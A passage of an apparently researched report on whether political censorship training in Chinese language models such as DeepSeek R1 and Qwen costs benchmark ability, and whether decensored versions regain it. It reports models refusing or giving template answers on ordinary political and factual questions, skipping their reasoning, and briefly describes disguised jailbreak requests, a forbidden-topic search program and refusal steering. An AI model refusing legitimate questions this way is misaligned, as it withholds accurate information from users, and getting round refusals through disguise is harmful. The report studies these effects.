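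The formula is also unreliable on small tests. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) points out that the formula gives a perfect score zero uncertainty, and recommends alternatives such as the Wilson interval. For a model that answers all 30 questions on a test correctly, the Wilson interval is about 89% to 100%.

By this standard, the drop on Chinese SimpleQA that DeepSeek attributed to safety training is probably real. The benchmark has 3,000 questions, so at R1's score the smallest detectable loss is about 3.5 points, and DeepSeek's figures imply a loss of more than 6 points.

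### Same questions, many runs

The original model and the altered one usually take the same test, which makes small differences easier to detect. Questions that both get right or both get wrong say nothing about which is better. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, therefore count only the disagreements. If the change did no harm, each disagreement is as likely to favour one model as the other, like a coin toss. If the models disagree on a share $d$ of the questions, the standard error of the difference is

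$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}.$$

Kübler and colleagues applied this test to several benchmarks together and could attribute even a drop of 0.3% to real damage. They were studying methods that make models cheaper to run, but the same statistics would apply to political training.

Even with pairing, a single run of AIME can detect only a large loss. The altered model would have to lose at least five questions and gain none, a fall of at least 17 points, before the result passed the usual 5% threshold. Four losses would not be enough, because four coin tosses all come up heads about 6% of the time, compared with about 3% for five.

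Repeated runs help more there. Language models pick their words partly at random, so the same model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) tested nine small reasoning models and found that scores varied by 5 to 15 points when only the random seed changed. It recommends averaging at least ten runs, though even that may be too few for some models. Microsoft's *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) found a wide spread in scores on the 2025 AIME for the 70-billion-weight model that DeepSeek distilled from R1, and warns that two sets of five runs can lead to different conclusions.

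In Miller's example of a 198-question test, the size of GPQA Diamond, sampling ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Further repetition helps less and less, because it averages out the randomness in the answers but not the error from the choice of questions. That error is smaller when comparing two versions of one model, because they tend to get the same questions wrong. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) used a coding benchmark to compare two models trained from the same starting point, and found that the choice of questions contributed only about a sixth as much error as the randomness in the answers. Testing a model before and after political training is the same kind of comparison, so repeated runs on the same questions could reveal a fairly small loss that a single published score for each model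 could not.

### No difference found is not the same as no difference

If a model scores 95% on MATH-500 before political training and 94% after it, the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a loss of 3.8 points to a gain of 1.8, treating the scores as independent. A researcher could truthfully report "no significant difference", but the data would fit a loss of two points as well as they fit no loss, and could not rule out a loss of more than three. A test with fewer questions would be even more likely to show no significant difference.

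To show that two models are equivalent, a researcher first states in advance a margin $m$, the largest difference that would be too small to matter. The researcher then uses two one-sided tests to check whether the data rule out a loss bigger than $m$ and a gain bigger than $m$. For both to succeed, the whole 90% confidence interval must fall between $-m$ and $+m$. A claim that political training merely did no harm requires only the test against a loss.

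Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, calculates how many questions this takes, assuming that the true difference is zero:

$$n = \left(\frac{1.64 + 0.84}{m}\right)^2 d.$$

Halving the margin quadruples the number of questions needed. Singh took the disagreement rate $d$ from public results for compressed models, which have less precise weights than their originals. At typical rates, a two-point margin takes 749 GPQA-style questions, almost four times as many as GPQA Diamond contains. The same margin takes 1,184 questions on GSM8K, which has just enough. On MMLU, two points takes 2,164 questions and one point takes 8,656. MMLU is large enough to test a claim like Huawei's, but only for the kind of knowledge it covers. Political training might cause more or less disagreement than compression does, and the number of questions needed would change in proportion.

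Singh also checked 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original. None had stated in advance how large a difference would still count as "as good". In 128 of the 145 comparisons where the two models had exactly the same accuracy, they got different questions right. Some of that is ordinary randomness, since Kübler and colleagues saw answers switch between right and wrong even when the model hadn't changed.

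Passing an equivalence test means little if the margin is wide. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, found that 12 models performed equivalently in the two languages within a margin of ten points. An ordinary paired test still detected real differences of up to 4.8 points in four of them. A ten-point margin may be sensible for comparing languages, but it would hide any capability loss that people seriously argue about.

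A researcher can also check a benchmark by deliberately damaging a copy of the model slightly and seeing whether the benchmark detects the loss. Kaplan (2026) ran a similar check on a method for measuring how fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour, in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. Kaplan first compared two samples from one unchanged model, which should show no difference, and then trained copies on known shares of harmful advice to see how small a change the method could detect.

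### How the test is run

All of this assumes that both models were tested under the same conditions, and small changes in conditions can change scores by more than the losses in dispute. In *Evaluation is All You Need* (June 2025), Sun, Lin and colleagues tested four of the smaller models that DeepSeek distilled from R1. They put every question to each model 64 times and averaged the results. When they repeated the same procedure, no score moved by more than 1.4 points. Single runs varied far more, and the 7-billion-weight model scored from 36.7% to 70% on AIME 2024.

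They then changed one setting at a time. Average scores varied by up to 3.9 points between public versions of the AIME questions, which differ in how they turn diagrams into text. Putting the instructions before the question rather than after it changed scores by less than 2 points, as did splitting the model across two chips. The largest effect was on GPQA Diamond, where changing the order of the options or the position of the correct one usually changed scores by more than 5 points. The models did best when the correct answer always came first. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that hardware can matter too. One model's AIME scores differed by up to 8 points between computer clusters.

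So it is risky to compare a decensored model's test score with the score that DeepSeek published for the original. On GPQA Diamond, the 7-billion-weight model scored 54.7% under Sun and colleagues' standard settings, while DeepSeek had reported 49.1%. If they had been testing a decensored copy, that gap of more than 5 points could have been mistaken for a gain from removing the censorship. Running both models on the same system with the same settings avoids this problem. It costs more but isn't difficult.

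### Tests that are too easy

The small standard errors at high scores in the table are a little misleading, because a test that a model has nearly mastered is also less sensitive to a loss. A standard model of test scores gives the chance of a correct answer as

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a-b)}},$$

where $a$ is the model's ability and $b$ the difficulty of the question. If $a$ falls by 0.2, a model that was getting half of such questions right loses about 5 points, while one that was getting 98% right loses only about 0.4. The random error shrinks as well, but more slowly. Detecting the same fall in ability therefore takes about 13 times as many questions at 98% as at 50%.

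Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, found that 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks were saturated, meaning the best models score too close together, near the top, for the test to separate them. Several leading models now score above 90% on MMLU, and the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 report no MMLU or MATH-500 scores, according to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026). The ceiling was less of a problem for R1 on AIME, where it scored about 80%, and on GPQA Diamond, where it scored lower, but these two tests also have the fewest questions.

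Models that all solve the easy questions can still differ on hard ones, and their solutions to the easy questions can show some of that difference. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) used an AI judge to compare pairs of models by their full solutions to questions both had answered correctly. The judge's verdicts predicted results on harder questions with about one-fifth the error of predictions from scores alone. The method was unreliable for mathematics and science in some periods, so testing on harder questions remains the safer way to look for a loss of capability.

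### Political questions in Chinese exams

C-Eval and a similar exam, CMMLU, contain political questions, so a change in their scores can reflect political conformity as well as capability. China Media Project found that both took questions from real Chinese exam papers on the internet, including papers on the Party's ideology. One question asks for the only source of Hong Kong's high degree of autonomy, and the answer marked correct is authorisation by the central government. CMMLU also has a "security study" section that covers China's national security law.

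Another question comes from a mock civil service exam in Hebei province. It presents an argument that Taiwanese people are not Chinese because the People's Republic does not govern them, and asks which other argument exposes the flaw. The correct choice has the same faulty logic: successful people have to eat in clothes, I am not successful, so I don't have to. A model can solve this without any view on Taiwan. Political training might even lead it to the wrong answer, if the word "Taiwan" triggers a template response.

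There are too few such questions to change the total score much. EvalScope, an evaluation toolkit from Alibaba's ModelScope community, lists 189 CMMLU questions on Marxist theory, 135 on security, 143 on high-school politics and 214 on law and morals. Together these are about 6% of the exam's roughly 11,500 questions, and many of them are probably uncontroversial. If political training raised a model's score on all four subjects by 10 points, its total score would rise by about 0.6 points. That would offset a loss of about 0.6 points in the other subjects, but not a large one.

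No one seems to have measured whether conformity training has this effect. A model can also know the official answer without such training. China Media Project notes that, in C-Eval's own results, ChatGPT did better on the ideology subjects than a model from Tsinghua University and Zhipu. Researchers can avoid the problem by reporting results without those subjects. *Xiezhi*'s developers, who released another Chinese benchmark in 2023, told their annotators to remove questions on politics and military matters from the start.

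## What happens to scores when political training is added

Naseh and colleagues ran the most direct kind of test. They trained copies of a small Qwen model with and without political examples and compared the copies' scores. DeepSeek, Huawei and the state-owned telecoms company China Unicom have reported results for much larger models, but the safety training for those models covered many subjects besides politics.

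### Thirty censored answers about Taiwan

Naseh and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to train seven versions of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, with five passes through the data. They trained one version, which serves as $M_0$, only on 1,000 worked reasoning examples that other researchers had collected to teach models to reason from very little data. They trained the other six on the same examples plus 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 30 questions about Taiwan, each paired with a template answer and an empty reasoning trace.

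The researchers then asked each version 200 new questions about Taiwan and had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, judge whether the answers were censored. Ten training examples produced censorship on 82% of the questions, and thirty examples, less than 3% of the training set, produced it on 95.5%.

The rate also depended on the style of the censored answer. It rose from 82% with ten template answers to 98.5% with a single fixed refusal sentence, perhaps because one repeated sentence is easier to memorise. The censorship also spread to political topics other than Taiwan.

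The versions scored as follows on non-political tests.

| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen model | 16.7% | 33.8% | 77.0% |
| Reasoning examples only | 16.7% | 41.9% | 84.6% |
| + 1 censored answer | 10.0% | 41.9% | 81.0% |
| + 2 | 20.0% | 46.0% | 80.0% |
| + 5 | 23.0% | 46.0% | 82.2% |
| + 10 | 20.0% | 44.9% | 81.0% |
| + 20 | 16.7% | 43.0% | 82.8% |
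| + 30 | 20.0% | 43.4% | 81.2% |

Naseh and colleagues conclude that performance was "largely unaffected" and sometimes improved. All six censored versions beat the original Qwen model on GPQA Diamond and MATH-500, but the reasoning examples explain those gains, so the fair comparison is with the second row.

### Did the mathematics score fall?

"Largely unaffected" is slightly too strong for MATH-500. The version without censored answers scored 84.6%, while all six censored versions scored lower, averaging 81.4%, a gap of about 16 problems out of 500.

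Luck could explain this. If the censored answers made no difference, the uncensored version would still have had a one in seven chance of scoring highest of the seven. A gap this large would be less likely. The six censored scores have a standard deviation of about one point, and a t-test based on that spread gives such a gap a probability of about 3%. But there were three benchmarks, and the chance that at least one would show a gap this unusual is about 9%.

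The gap also does not grow with the number of censored answers. The version trained on one censored answer scored 3.6 points lower than the uncensored version, the version with thirty scored 3.4 points lower, and the best of the six scores came from the version with twenty. If political examples overwrote mathematical skill or weakened the habit of reasoning, more of them should do more damage. A single template answer about Taiwan is unlikely to have made the model fail 18 more mathematics problems while another 29 did no further harm. More likely, the uncensored version scored high by chance. Adding even one example can change the order of the training data, and fine-tuning the same model twice can easily give scores a point or two apart.

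The other two tests show no sign of a loss. On GPQA Diamond, all six censored versions matched or beat the uncensored one, by 2.3 points on average. On AIME, the censored versions solved between three and seven of the 30 problems, and the uncensored version solved five. Across all three tests, the uncensored version answered about 511 of the 728 questions correctly and the censored ones averaged about 500, a gap of 1.5 points that comes entirely from MATH-500.

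The experiment had only one training run for each number of censored answers, so it can rule out a large loss but not a small one. For the version with thirty censored answers, the 95% confidence interval on MATH-500 runs from a gain of about 1 point to a loss of about 8, assuming the two scores are independent. On GPQA Diamond it runs from a gain of 11 to a loss of 8. These intervals reflect only testing error, and including random variation between training runs would widen them. If that variation is about one point, as it appears to be across the six censored versions, reliably detecting a one-point loss on MATH-500 would take about 16 runs with censored answers and 16 without, which is feasible for a model this small.

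The experiment also differs from how Chinese companies train their models. Its training data had at least 33 reasoning examples for every political one, which probably helped preserve the model's mathematical ability. The political training covered one topic and used no reinforcement learning. Alibaba had presumably given Qwen some political training already, so the experiment measures the loss in capability from adding more, which may be smaller than the loss from the first round.

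### Skipped reasoning on science questions

The most worrying result is that versions trained on more censored answers more often answered science questions without writing a reasoning trace. Naseh and colleagues tested the seven versions on biology, chemistry and physics questions from OpenThoughts-114k, a public collection of reasoning problems.

This would be expected if the model had learned too broad a rule about when to skip its reasoning. Thirty examples about Taiwan could have taught it to skip reasoning on questions about Taiwan, or on any question that asks for facts rather than a calculation.

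As Naseh and colleagues point out, an answer without a trace is not necessarily wrong. GPQA Diamond covers the same three sciences, and scores on it did not fall. But this is weaker reassurance than it sounds. Suppose that a version skips its reasoning on a share $s$ of the GPQA questions and does only as well on those as the original Qwen model, which had no reasoning training. Its score would then fall by

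$$\Delta = s \times (41.9 - 33.8) = 8.1\,s \text{ points}.$$

Even if the model skipped a fifth of its traces, it would lose only 1.6 points, or about three questions out of 198, which is too small a drop for the test to detect.

Skipping reasoning would lower a stronger reasoning model's score more, because it gains more from reasoning. On AIME, R1 scored 79.8%, and V3, which does not write long reasoning traces, scored 39.2%. If R1 skipped its reasoning on one problem in twenty and did only as well as V3 on those problems, its score would fall by about two points, though nothing suggests that it skips reasoning in competition mathematics.

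### DeepSeek's safety training

DeepSeek estimated that R1 lost more than six points on Chinese SimpleQA because safety training made it refuse some questions. The January 2025 version of *DeepSeek-R1* does not give the number of refusals or an exact score for the model without that training. A later revision includes the same scores but no longer gives this explanation in the passage that discusses the benchmarks.

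"Safety" here covers much more than politics. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning data included 12,000 questions to test whether answers were harmless, alongside about 80,000 problems in mathematics, code, science and logic. The company's published list of safety problems has 28 subcategories in four groups: discrimination, crime, harmful behaviour, and moral and ethical issues. None of the four groups is about political speech. The closest reference to politics is in the instructions for the filter on DeepSeek's hosted service, which require answers to comply with "relevant local policies, laws, and regulations".

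There is still some reason to think politics caused most of the refusals on the quiz. DeepSeek tested both models, without the filter, on 1,120 Chinese and English questions from the four groups, and R1 refused 5.6% while V3 refused 8.1%. So R1 was no more reluctant than V3 to discuss crime or discrimination. But Naseh and colleagues found R1 far more restrictive than V3 on political prompts. If R1 refused more questions than V3 on a quiz of short Chinese facts, its political training is a better explanation than general caution.

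R1 can also be compared with its predecessor R1-Zero, which had no safety training. The table shows both models' scores. LiveCodeBench is a set of competitive programming problems, and CNMO is a Chinese mathematics olympiad for high-school students.

| Test | R1-Zero | R1 | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese SimpleQA | 66.4% | 63.7% | −2.7 |
| SimpleQA (English) | 30.3% | 30.1% | −0.2 |
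| C-Eval | 92.8% | 91.8% | −1.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.8% | 71.5% | −4.3 |
| CNMO 2024 | 88.1% | 78.8% | −9.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 79.8% | +1.9 |
| MATH-500 | 95.9% | 97.3% | +1.4 |
| MMLU | 88.8% | 90.8% | +2.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 50.0% | 65.9% | +15.9 |

The quiz scores fit the explanation that R1 refused some Chinese questions, since R1 did worse than R1-Zero in Chinese and almost the same in English. R1 also scored lower on GPQA Diamond, where DeepSeek marks the difference as statistically significant, and on the Chinese mathematics olympiad, which could indicate wider damage. But R1 went through other training that R1-Zero did not, including fine-tuning on traces filtered for readability and the reward for keeping to one language, and any of this could have lowered the science score. The olympiad covers a single year and has few problems, and R1 did better than R1-Zero on the other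 two mathematics tests.

DeepSeek also published coding scores from before and after the final stage of R1's training, the stage that included the safety rewards. On LiveCodeBench, the model solved all the easy problems both times. Its score rose from 81.4% to 83.5% on medium problems and from 33.2% to 34.4% on hard ones. The same stage also rewarded correct code, so the safety rewards could have caused a small loss that other parts of the training offset.

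### DeepSeek-R1-Safe

Huawei and Zhejiang University added a second round of political training to the finished R1. DeepSeek was apparently not involved, according to The Standard's *Chinas Huawei co develops DeepSeek model improves censoring*. Jackson (2025), in *Huawei Unveils 'Safe' DeepSeek Model to Meet China’s AI Content Rules*, describes the resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Safe, as safe by the Chinese government's standards.

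Zhejiang University and Huawei's code repository, *DeepSeek-R1-Safe 框架*, outlines their method. The developers wrote safety examples in Chinese and English, based on Chinese and foreign laws and on "core values". They used these for supervised training, then applied reinforcement learning and evaluated both safety and general ability. Unlike R1's template answers, the examples include reasoning about safety as well as a safe reply. A model trained to reason before refusing should be less likely to learn to skip its reasoning trace, so this method may do less harm to reasoning than DeepSeek's.

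The AI Track's *Huawei and Zhejiang University Launch DeepSeek-R1-Safe at Huawei Connect 2025* reports that DeepSeek-R1-Safe blocked nearly 100% of undisguised requests in 14 categories of harmful content, including politically sensitive subjects. The model resisted just over 40% of attempts to disguise a request, for example as role-play or in code. Its overall safety score was 83%, 8 to 15% better than the scores of the original R1 and a large Qwen model.

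The developers measured general ability on MMLU, GSM8K and C-Eval, and Huawei reported a loss of less than 1%. These benchmarks are poorly suited to detecting a loss in a model like R1, because none of them covers competition mathematics or programming, where long reasoning traces matter most.

The "less than 1%" figure is also ambiguous. It could mean a loss of less than one percentage point or less than 1% of the original score, and it could be an average across tests, with a bigger fall on one of them. The repository contains no benchmark scores, so readers can't check which is meant. It also doesn't give the size of the training set or how much of it is political.

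Even if the figure is right, DeepSeek's own training could already have caused most of any loss from political training. The low success rate against disguised requests also suggests that the new training did not change the model very deeply. Teaching a model to recognise a forbidden subject in any disguise might take heavier training, which could lower scores more.

The developers released the weights, so an outside laboratory could check the claim by running R1 and R1-Safe on the same questions with the same settings. The main obstacle is hardware, since the instructions require at least eight of Huawei's AI servers.

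### China Unicom's retrained models

China Unicom published more detail about a similar project. Its researchers first measured how well DeepSeek's models met Chinese safety standards, and R1 did surprisingly badly. According to *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025), R1 got 71.1% of the benchmark's multiple-choice questions about risky content right, and V3 got 84.2%. In the category "violation of values", R1 scored 64.9%, almost 29 points behind the best Qwen model.

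Yet R1 declined to answer 94% of risky questions from the same category when asked them directly. It was good at refusing or deflecting but poor at recognising risky content in a multiple-choice test. This fits the earlier finding that R1 censors direct questions but not translations or summaries.

*Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) describes the retraining that followed. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of seven models, R1 and the six smaller ones that DeepSeek had distilled from it, on about 50,000 examples. Some taught safe answers. The rest were reasoning problems, included because the researchers expected that safety data alone might damage the models' reasoning.

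The paper doesn't say how many of the examples were political, and the number was probably small. Its description of the safety data mentions only discrimination and infringement of rights. Each of the six distilled models improved most at recognising some form of discrimination, such as sexism or ageism. R1 instead improved most on "inciting separatism", where it gained 72 points, so it must have scored 28% or less before. Some of the data therefore probably taught political judgements, or at least carried over to them.

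The effect on ability varied by test. The table gives the range of changes across the models.

| Test | Largest fall (points) | Best result (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | −3.1 (8-billion-weight Llama model) | +1.1 (14-billion-weight Qwen model) |
| GPQA | −1.8 (R1) | +5.0 (14-billion-weight Qwen model) |
| LiveCodeBench | −4.1 | −0.3 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that reasoning did not decline significantly. That is fair for mathematics and science, where some models gained and others lost. R1's overall accuracy on safety rose by 20 points, the most of any model, and its loss of 1.8 points on GPQA is well within the noise for a test of that size. The largest loss in mathematics came from a model whose safety score improved less than R1's, so the size of a model's loss does not depend simply on how much its safety score improved.

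Coding scores, by contrast, fell in all seven models. If the retraining had no effect on coding, this would happen by chance less than 1% of the time, so the retraining probably did a little harm. Zhang and colleagues regard the losses as small compared with the gains in safety. That may be right for a company that has to satisfy a regulator, but a loss of up to four points is larger than Huawei's "less than 1%".

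It is much less clear that the safety examples caused the loss, let alone the political ones. Further training on almost anything can weaken a skill that the new data barely covers, and Zhang and colleagues do not say how much of their reasoning data was code. The six distilled models had hardly censored anything before, so this was close to their first political training, but it was also their first training on the rest of the 50,000 examples. The reasoning problems could just as easily have hidden a loss elsewhere. Lessons about discrimination are unlikely to have raised GPQA scores by five points, and if the reasoning problems did, they may have offset some damage from the safety data. Training a copy of each model on only the reasoning problems would have separated the two effects, but Zhang and colleagues do not report doing so.

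## What happens to scores when political training is removed

Several companies have removed the political behaviour from finished Chinese models. Those that report ability scores for the resulting models found almost no change. They are probably right about the scores, but this is weaker evidence than it seems about whether political training made the models less capable.

### How Perplexity made R1-1776

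Perplexity released R1-1776 in February 2025, aiming to remove the Chinese government's official positions from R1 while keeping its reasoning ability. According to Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship*, the company had human experts list about 300 topics that the Chinese Communist Party censors. It then built a classifier to find user questions about those topics in several languages. It kept 40,000 prompts, all from users who had agreed to this use, and excluded any that contained personal information.

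Each prompt also needed a good answer. DeepLearning.AI's *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* describes factual answers with reasoning traces that imitated R1's usual style. Perplexity found these answers hard to obtain, and The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from DeepSeek R1* reports that the company has not disclosed its sources for them.

The traces matter because R1 censors mainly by skipping its reasoning. Perplexity's examples taught the model to reason about Taiwan as it already did about everything else, so there was little reason for its behavior on other subjects to change. The examples were also fairly few, about a twentieth as many as the 800,000 DeepSeek had used to fine-tune R1.

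Perplexity then tested R1-1776 and several other models on more than 1,000 sensitive prompts, and had human and AI judges look for evasive or sanitized answers. R1 censored its answers to about 85% of the prompts, DeepSeek's V3 about 73%, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 5%, and R1-1776 none.

### Scores before and after

DeepSeek reports that R1 scores 90.8% on MMLU, 92.2% on DROP and 97.3% on MATH-500. R1-1776 scored within a few tenths of a point of the original on all three, according to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*.

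On AIME 2024, the same article gives 79.8% for R1-1776 and 80.96% for R1, which would be a loss of 1.2 points. The two figures are probably swapped, because *DeepSeek-R1* reports 79.8% for R1. If so, R1-1776 did slightly better than the original. Either way, the difference is about a third of one problem on a 30-problem test, which is too small to show a gain or a loss.

Perplexity also released a decensored version of a smaller model, R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which DeepSeek had made by training Meta's 70-billion-weight Llama on R1's outputs. Perplexity's *R1 1776 Distill Llama 70B* gives exact scores for both models.

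| Test | DeepSeek's 70B model | Perplexity's 70B model | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censored answers about China | 80.53% | 0.2% | −80.33 |
| Perplexity's internal benchmarks (average) | 47.64 | 48.4 | +0.76 |
| AIME 2024 | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| MATH-500 | 94.5% | 94.8% | +0.3 |
| MMLU | 88.52% | 88.40% | −0.12 |
| DROP | 84.55% | 84.83% | +0.28 |
| GPQA | 65.2% | 65.05% | −0.15 |

The changes are tiny, with some scores rising and others falling. The gain on MATH-500 is one or two problems out of 500. MMLU gives the most precise comparison. If the two models' results differed on 5% of its questions, the 95% confidence interval for the change would run from a loss of about half a point to a gain of a quarter of a point.

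The other comparisons are less exact than they appear. Perplexity tested DeepSeek's model only on MMLU and DROP, and took its AIME, MATH-500 and GPQA scores from DeepSeek's paper. Differences in settings between two laboratories can move a score by several points, which could easily have hidden a real change of two or three points on AIME or GPQA. The public tests in the table are all in English, and none covers coding.

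### How censored was the 70B model?

The scores for the 70B pair can measure the effect of removing political training only if DeepSeek's version had much of it. In Perplexity's test, that version censored 80.5% of prompts, but in a test by Naseh and colleagues it censored 0.15%, or about 15 of 10,030.

Most of this disagreement probably comes from what each side counted as censorship. Naseh and colleagues counted outright refusals and template answers. Perplexity also counted answers that its judges found evasive or "overly sanitized". If a model reasoned at length about Xinjiang and then described only the region's economic growth, Perplexity's judges would probably call the answer censored, while Naseh and colleagues would not. The gap is similar for V3, which censored 73% of prompts by Perplexity's count and 13.4% by Naseh and colleagues' count. The prompts also differed. Perplexity's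 were in several languages, while those Naseh and colleagues gave the distilled models were all in English.

The results of a third study are harder to explain by definitions alone. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that searches for subjects a model refuses to discuss. For each candidate subject, the program generates six requests for help and counts the subject as refused if at least half fail. DeepSeek's 70B model refused requests about Taiwan, Tibet, human rights and the Chinese political system, among other subjects. The Llama model it was built on answered requests about the same subjects. Since these were refusals rather than bland answers, even the narrower definition should have counted them.

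Part of the explanation may be that a program that searches for refusals will find them even when ordinary questions rarely trigger them. The way each team ran the model may also matter. Rager and colleagues often saw it refuse with an empty reasoning trace, while Naseh and colleagues saw almost no empty traces in the distilled models. R1 itself mostly stops censoring once its trace has begun. If the software that Naseh and colleagues used opened the trace automatically, it could have hidden much of the censorship. Neither paper tests this.

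Rager and colleagues also checked whether skipping the trace causes refusals. They forced an empty trace on 100 harmless requests that the model would normally have answered, and it refused three of them, including a question about types of tea and their origins. Skipping the trace and refusing are therefore connected, but only loosely. The model also left its trace empty before some short, harmless answers when it wasn't forced to.

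DeepSeek's 70B model had therefore picked up some political conformity, but probably much less than R1 had, so removing that conformity gives weaker evidence of how DeepSeek's political training affected R1.

### A fault that looked like lost ability

In late February 2025, R1-1776 briefly appeared to have lost much of its reasoning ability. Hugging Face user sszymczyk had tested it and DeepSeek R1 on puzzles where the model must work out how two people are related from a list of family relationships, and reported the results in *This model performs worse in complex problems compared to the DeepSeek R1*. The scores are the share of puzzles each model solved.

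| People in the puzzle | R1 | R1-1776 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.965 | 0.980 |
| 16 | 0.980 | 0.975 |
| 32 | 0.945 | 0.675 |
| 64 | 0.780 | 0.205 |

A Perplexity engineer suspected that a length limit had cut R1-1776's answers short, but none of the outputs had come near the limit. The reasoning traces began normally, then filled with words in capitals, words run together or broken up by stray spaces, and accents on English names. The engineer found a fault in the system Perplexity used to offer the model to the public. A copy running on a system without the fault scored 0.775 on the 64-person puzzles, almost the same as R1's score.

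Perplexity fixed the fault and gave sszymczyk free credits to rerun the tests, and R1-1776 then ranked first on the benchmark. On harder puzzles with 128 people, the two models scored almost the same. The engineer said that Perplexity had only tried to maintain R1's reasoning, and attributed any remaining differences to noise.

The retest is better evidence than Perplexity's own table that R1-1776 kept R1's reasoning ability, because the puzzles need long chains of reasoning and the tester was an outsider whose only obvious stake in the result was having reported a problem. In the original test, the faulty system did as well as R1 on puzzles with 8 or 16 people, presumably because its reasoning degraded slowly enough to finish a short problem. Testing only easy puzzles would have missed the fault, and a tester who used only hard ones might have concluded that removing censorship lowers scores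 by 57 points.

### Worse answers about Chinese politics

Removal did seem to have at least one drawback. Naseh and colleagues took 600 prompts that R1 censors, 200 each from Reddit, Twitter and a language model. For each prompt, they compared R1-1776's answer with the one R1 gave when they wrote the start of its reasoning. Two OpenAI models judged which answer was more accurate.

| Judge | Preferred R1's answer | Preferred R1-1776's answer |
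|---|---|---|
| o3 | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.2% | 41.8% |

If the two sets of answers had been equally good, either result would have come up by chance less than once in 10,000 tries. In one answer, R1-1776 described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests and a co-author of Charter 08, a manifesto for democracy. GPT-4.1 marked both statements as false. R1's answer correctly traced the start of his activism to the Democracy Wall movement of the late 1970s and listed him as a signer of the charter.

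The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. A judge's preference for one answer doesn't measure how many errors the other contains, and the two judges may favor the same style. GPT-4.1 also rated R1's answers closer to a third OpenAI model's answers 70% of the time, but that doesn't add much, since the third model can also be wrong. Naseh and colleagues used R1-1776 through Perplexity's own service, which had more than one fault that spring. They found no censorship in its 10,030 answers, so they had probably avoided at least the fault that brought censorship back.

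All of these questions were political, so the errors do not count towards $C$, but Perplexity's retraining seems to have made some answers worse. One possible reason is that the 40,000 examples contained facts R1 hadn't learned. Training a model on such facts can lead it to generate unsupported claims.

### Microsoft's version of R1

Microsoft also retrained R1, using many more examples. According to Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1*, the company used about 350,000 examples in many languages on subjects where people had reported bias. It added another 110,000 from Tulu 3, an open collection of training data, to make the model better at declining harmful requests. The total is more than half the number of examples DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1.

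The company tested the new model on 3,300 prompts that R1 had blocked, in 11 languages. It answered 99.3% of them, the same share as R1-1776, and its answers scored higher for relevance. It also produced less harmful content than R1 or R1-1776 on 320 dangerous or illegal requests.

Microsoft says MAI-DS-R1's general ability is on par with R1's and slightly better than R1-1776's. The clearest difference was on the Chinese part of MGSM, a set of primary school mathematics problems in several languages, where R1-1776 had a "significant regression".

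This reported loss was on a non-political task in Chinese, so Perplexity's public tests, which are in English, would not have detected it. Perplexity's training prompts were about Chinese politics and came in several languages, so many were presumably in Chinese, and any overwriting might well have been worst in Chinese. But the Chinese part of MGSM has only 250 problems, so a drop of a few points could be chance. A model can also lose marks on such a test by changing the language or format of its answers. Microsoft also had a rival product to promote.

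If the loss is real, Perplexity's retraining caused it, not DeepSeek's political training, because R1 had gone through that political training and did well on the same problems. Retraining can also avoid such a loss, since MAI-DS-R1 answered just as many blocked prompts without one.

### Decensored Qwen models

Fine-tuning on tens of thousands of examples risks side effects like these. Researchers at the Spanish company Multiverse Computing tried to avoid them by adjusting the signals inside a Qwen model with 80 billion weights while it was running, without changing its weights (García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus, 2025, *Refusal Steering*). The model stopped refusing political questions, and its scores on general benchmarks stayed close to the original's. The method also worked on a model with 4 billion weights.

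This supports the idea that political behaviour is separable from other abilities, at least in Qwen. If the mechanism that produces political refusals had been interfering with ordinary tasks, switching it off should have raised the scores. However, the experiment can't show whether political training overwrote other skills, because the weights were the same in both tests and any damage stored in them would have affected both.

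Multiverse later released a decensored copy of the 80-billion-weight model. In its announcement, *Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking-Uncensored Release* (2025), the company promises "identical behavior" on prompts that the original did not censor. On the model's page, *Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking-Uncensored*, it makes a similar promise about prompts unrelated to sensitive Chinese topics and says that benchmark performance is "effectively unchanged" in reasoning, code and general tests. The claim about benchmarks is easier to believe than the one about behaviour, because two models with the same score often get different questions right, as Singh found with compressed models.

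In July 2026 Multiverse Computing (2026) announced decensored versions of two newer models, Zhipu's GLM 5.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 27B, this time made by changing the weights. On the company's internal benchmark, they answered about as often as models with no such restrictions. The benchmark measures willingness to answer, which can increase without any change in ability.

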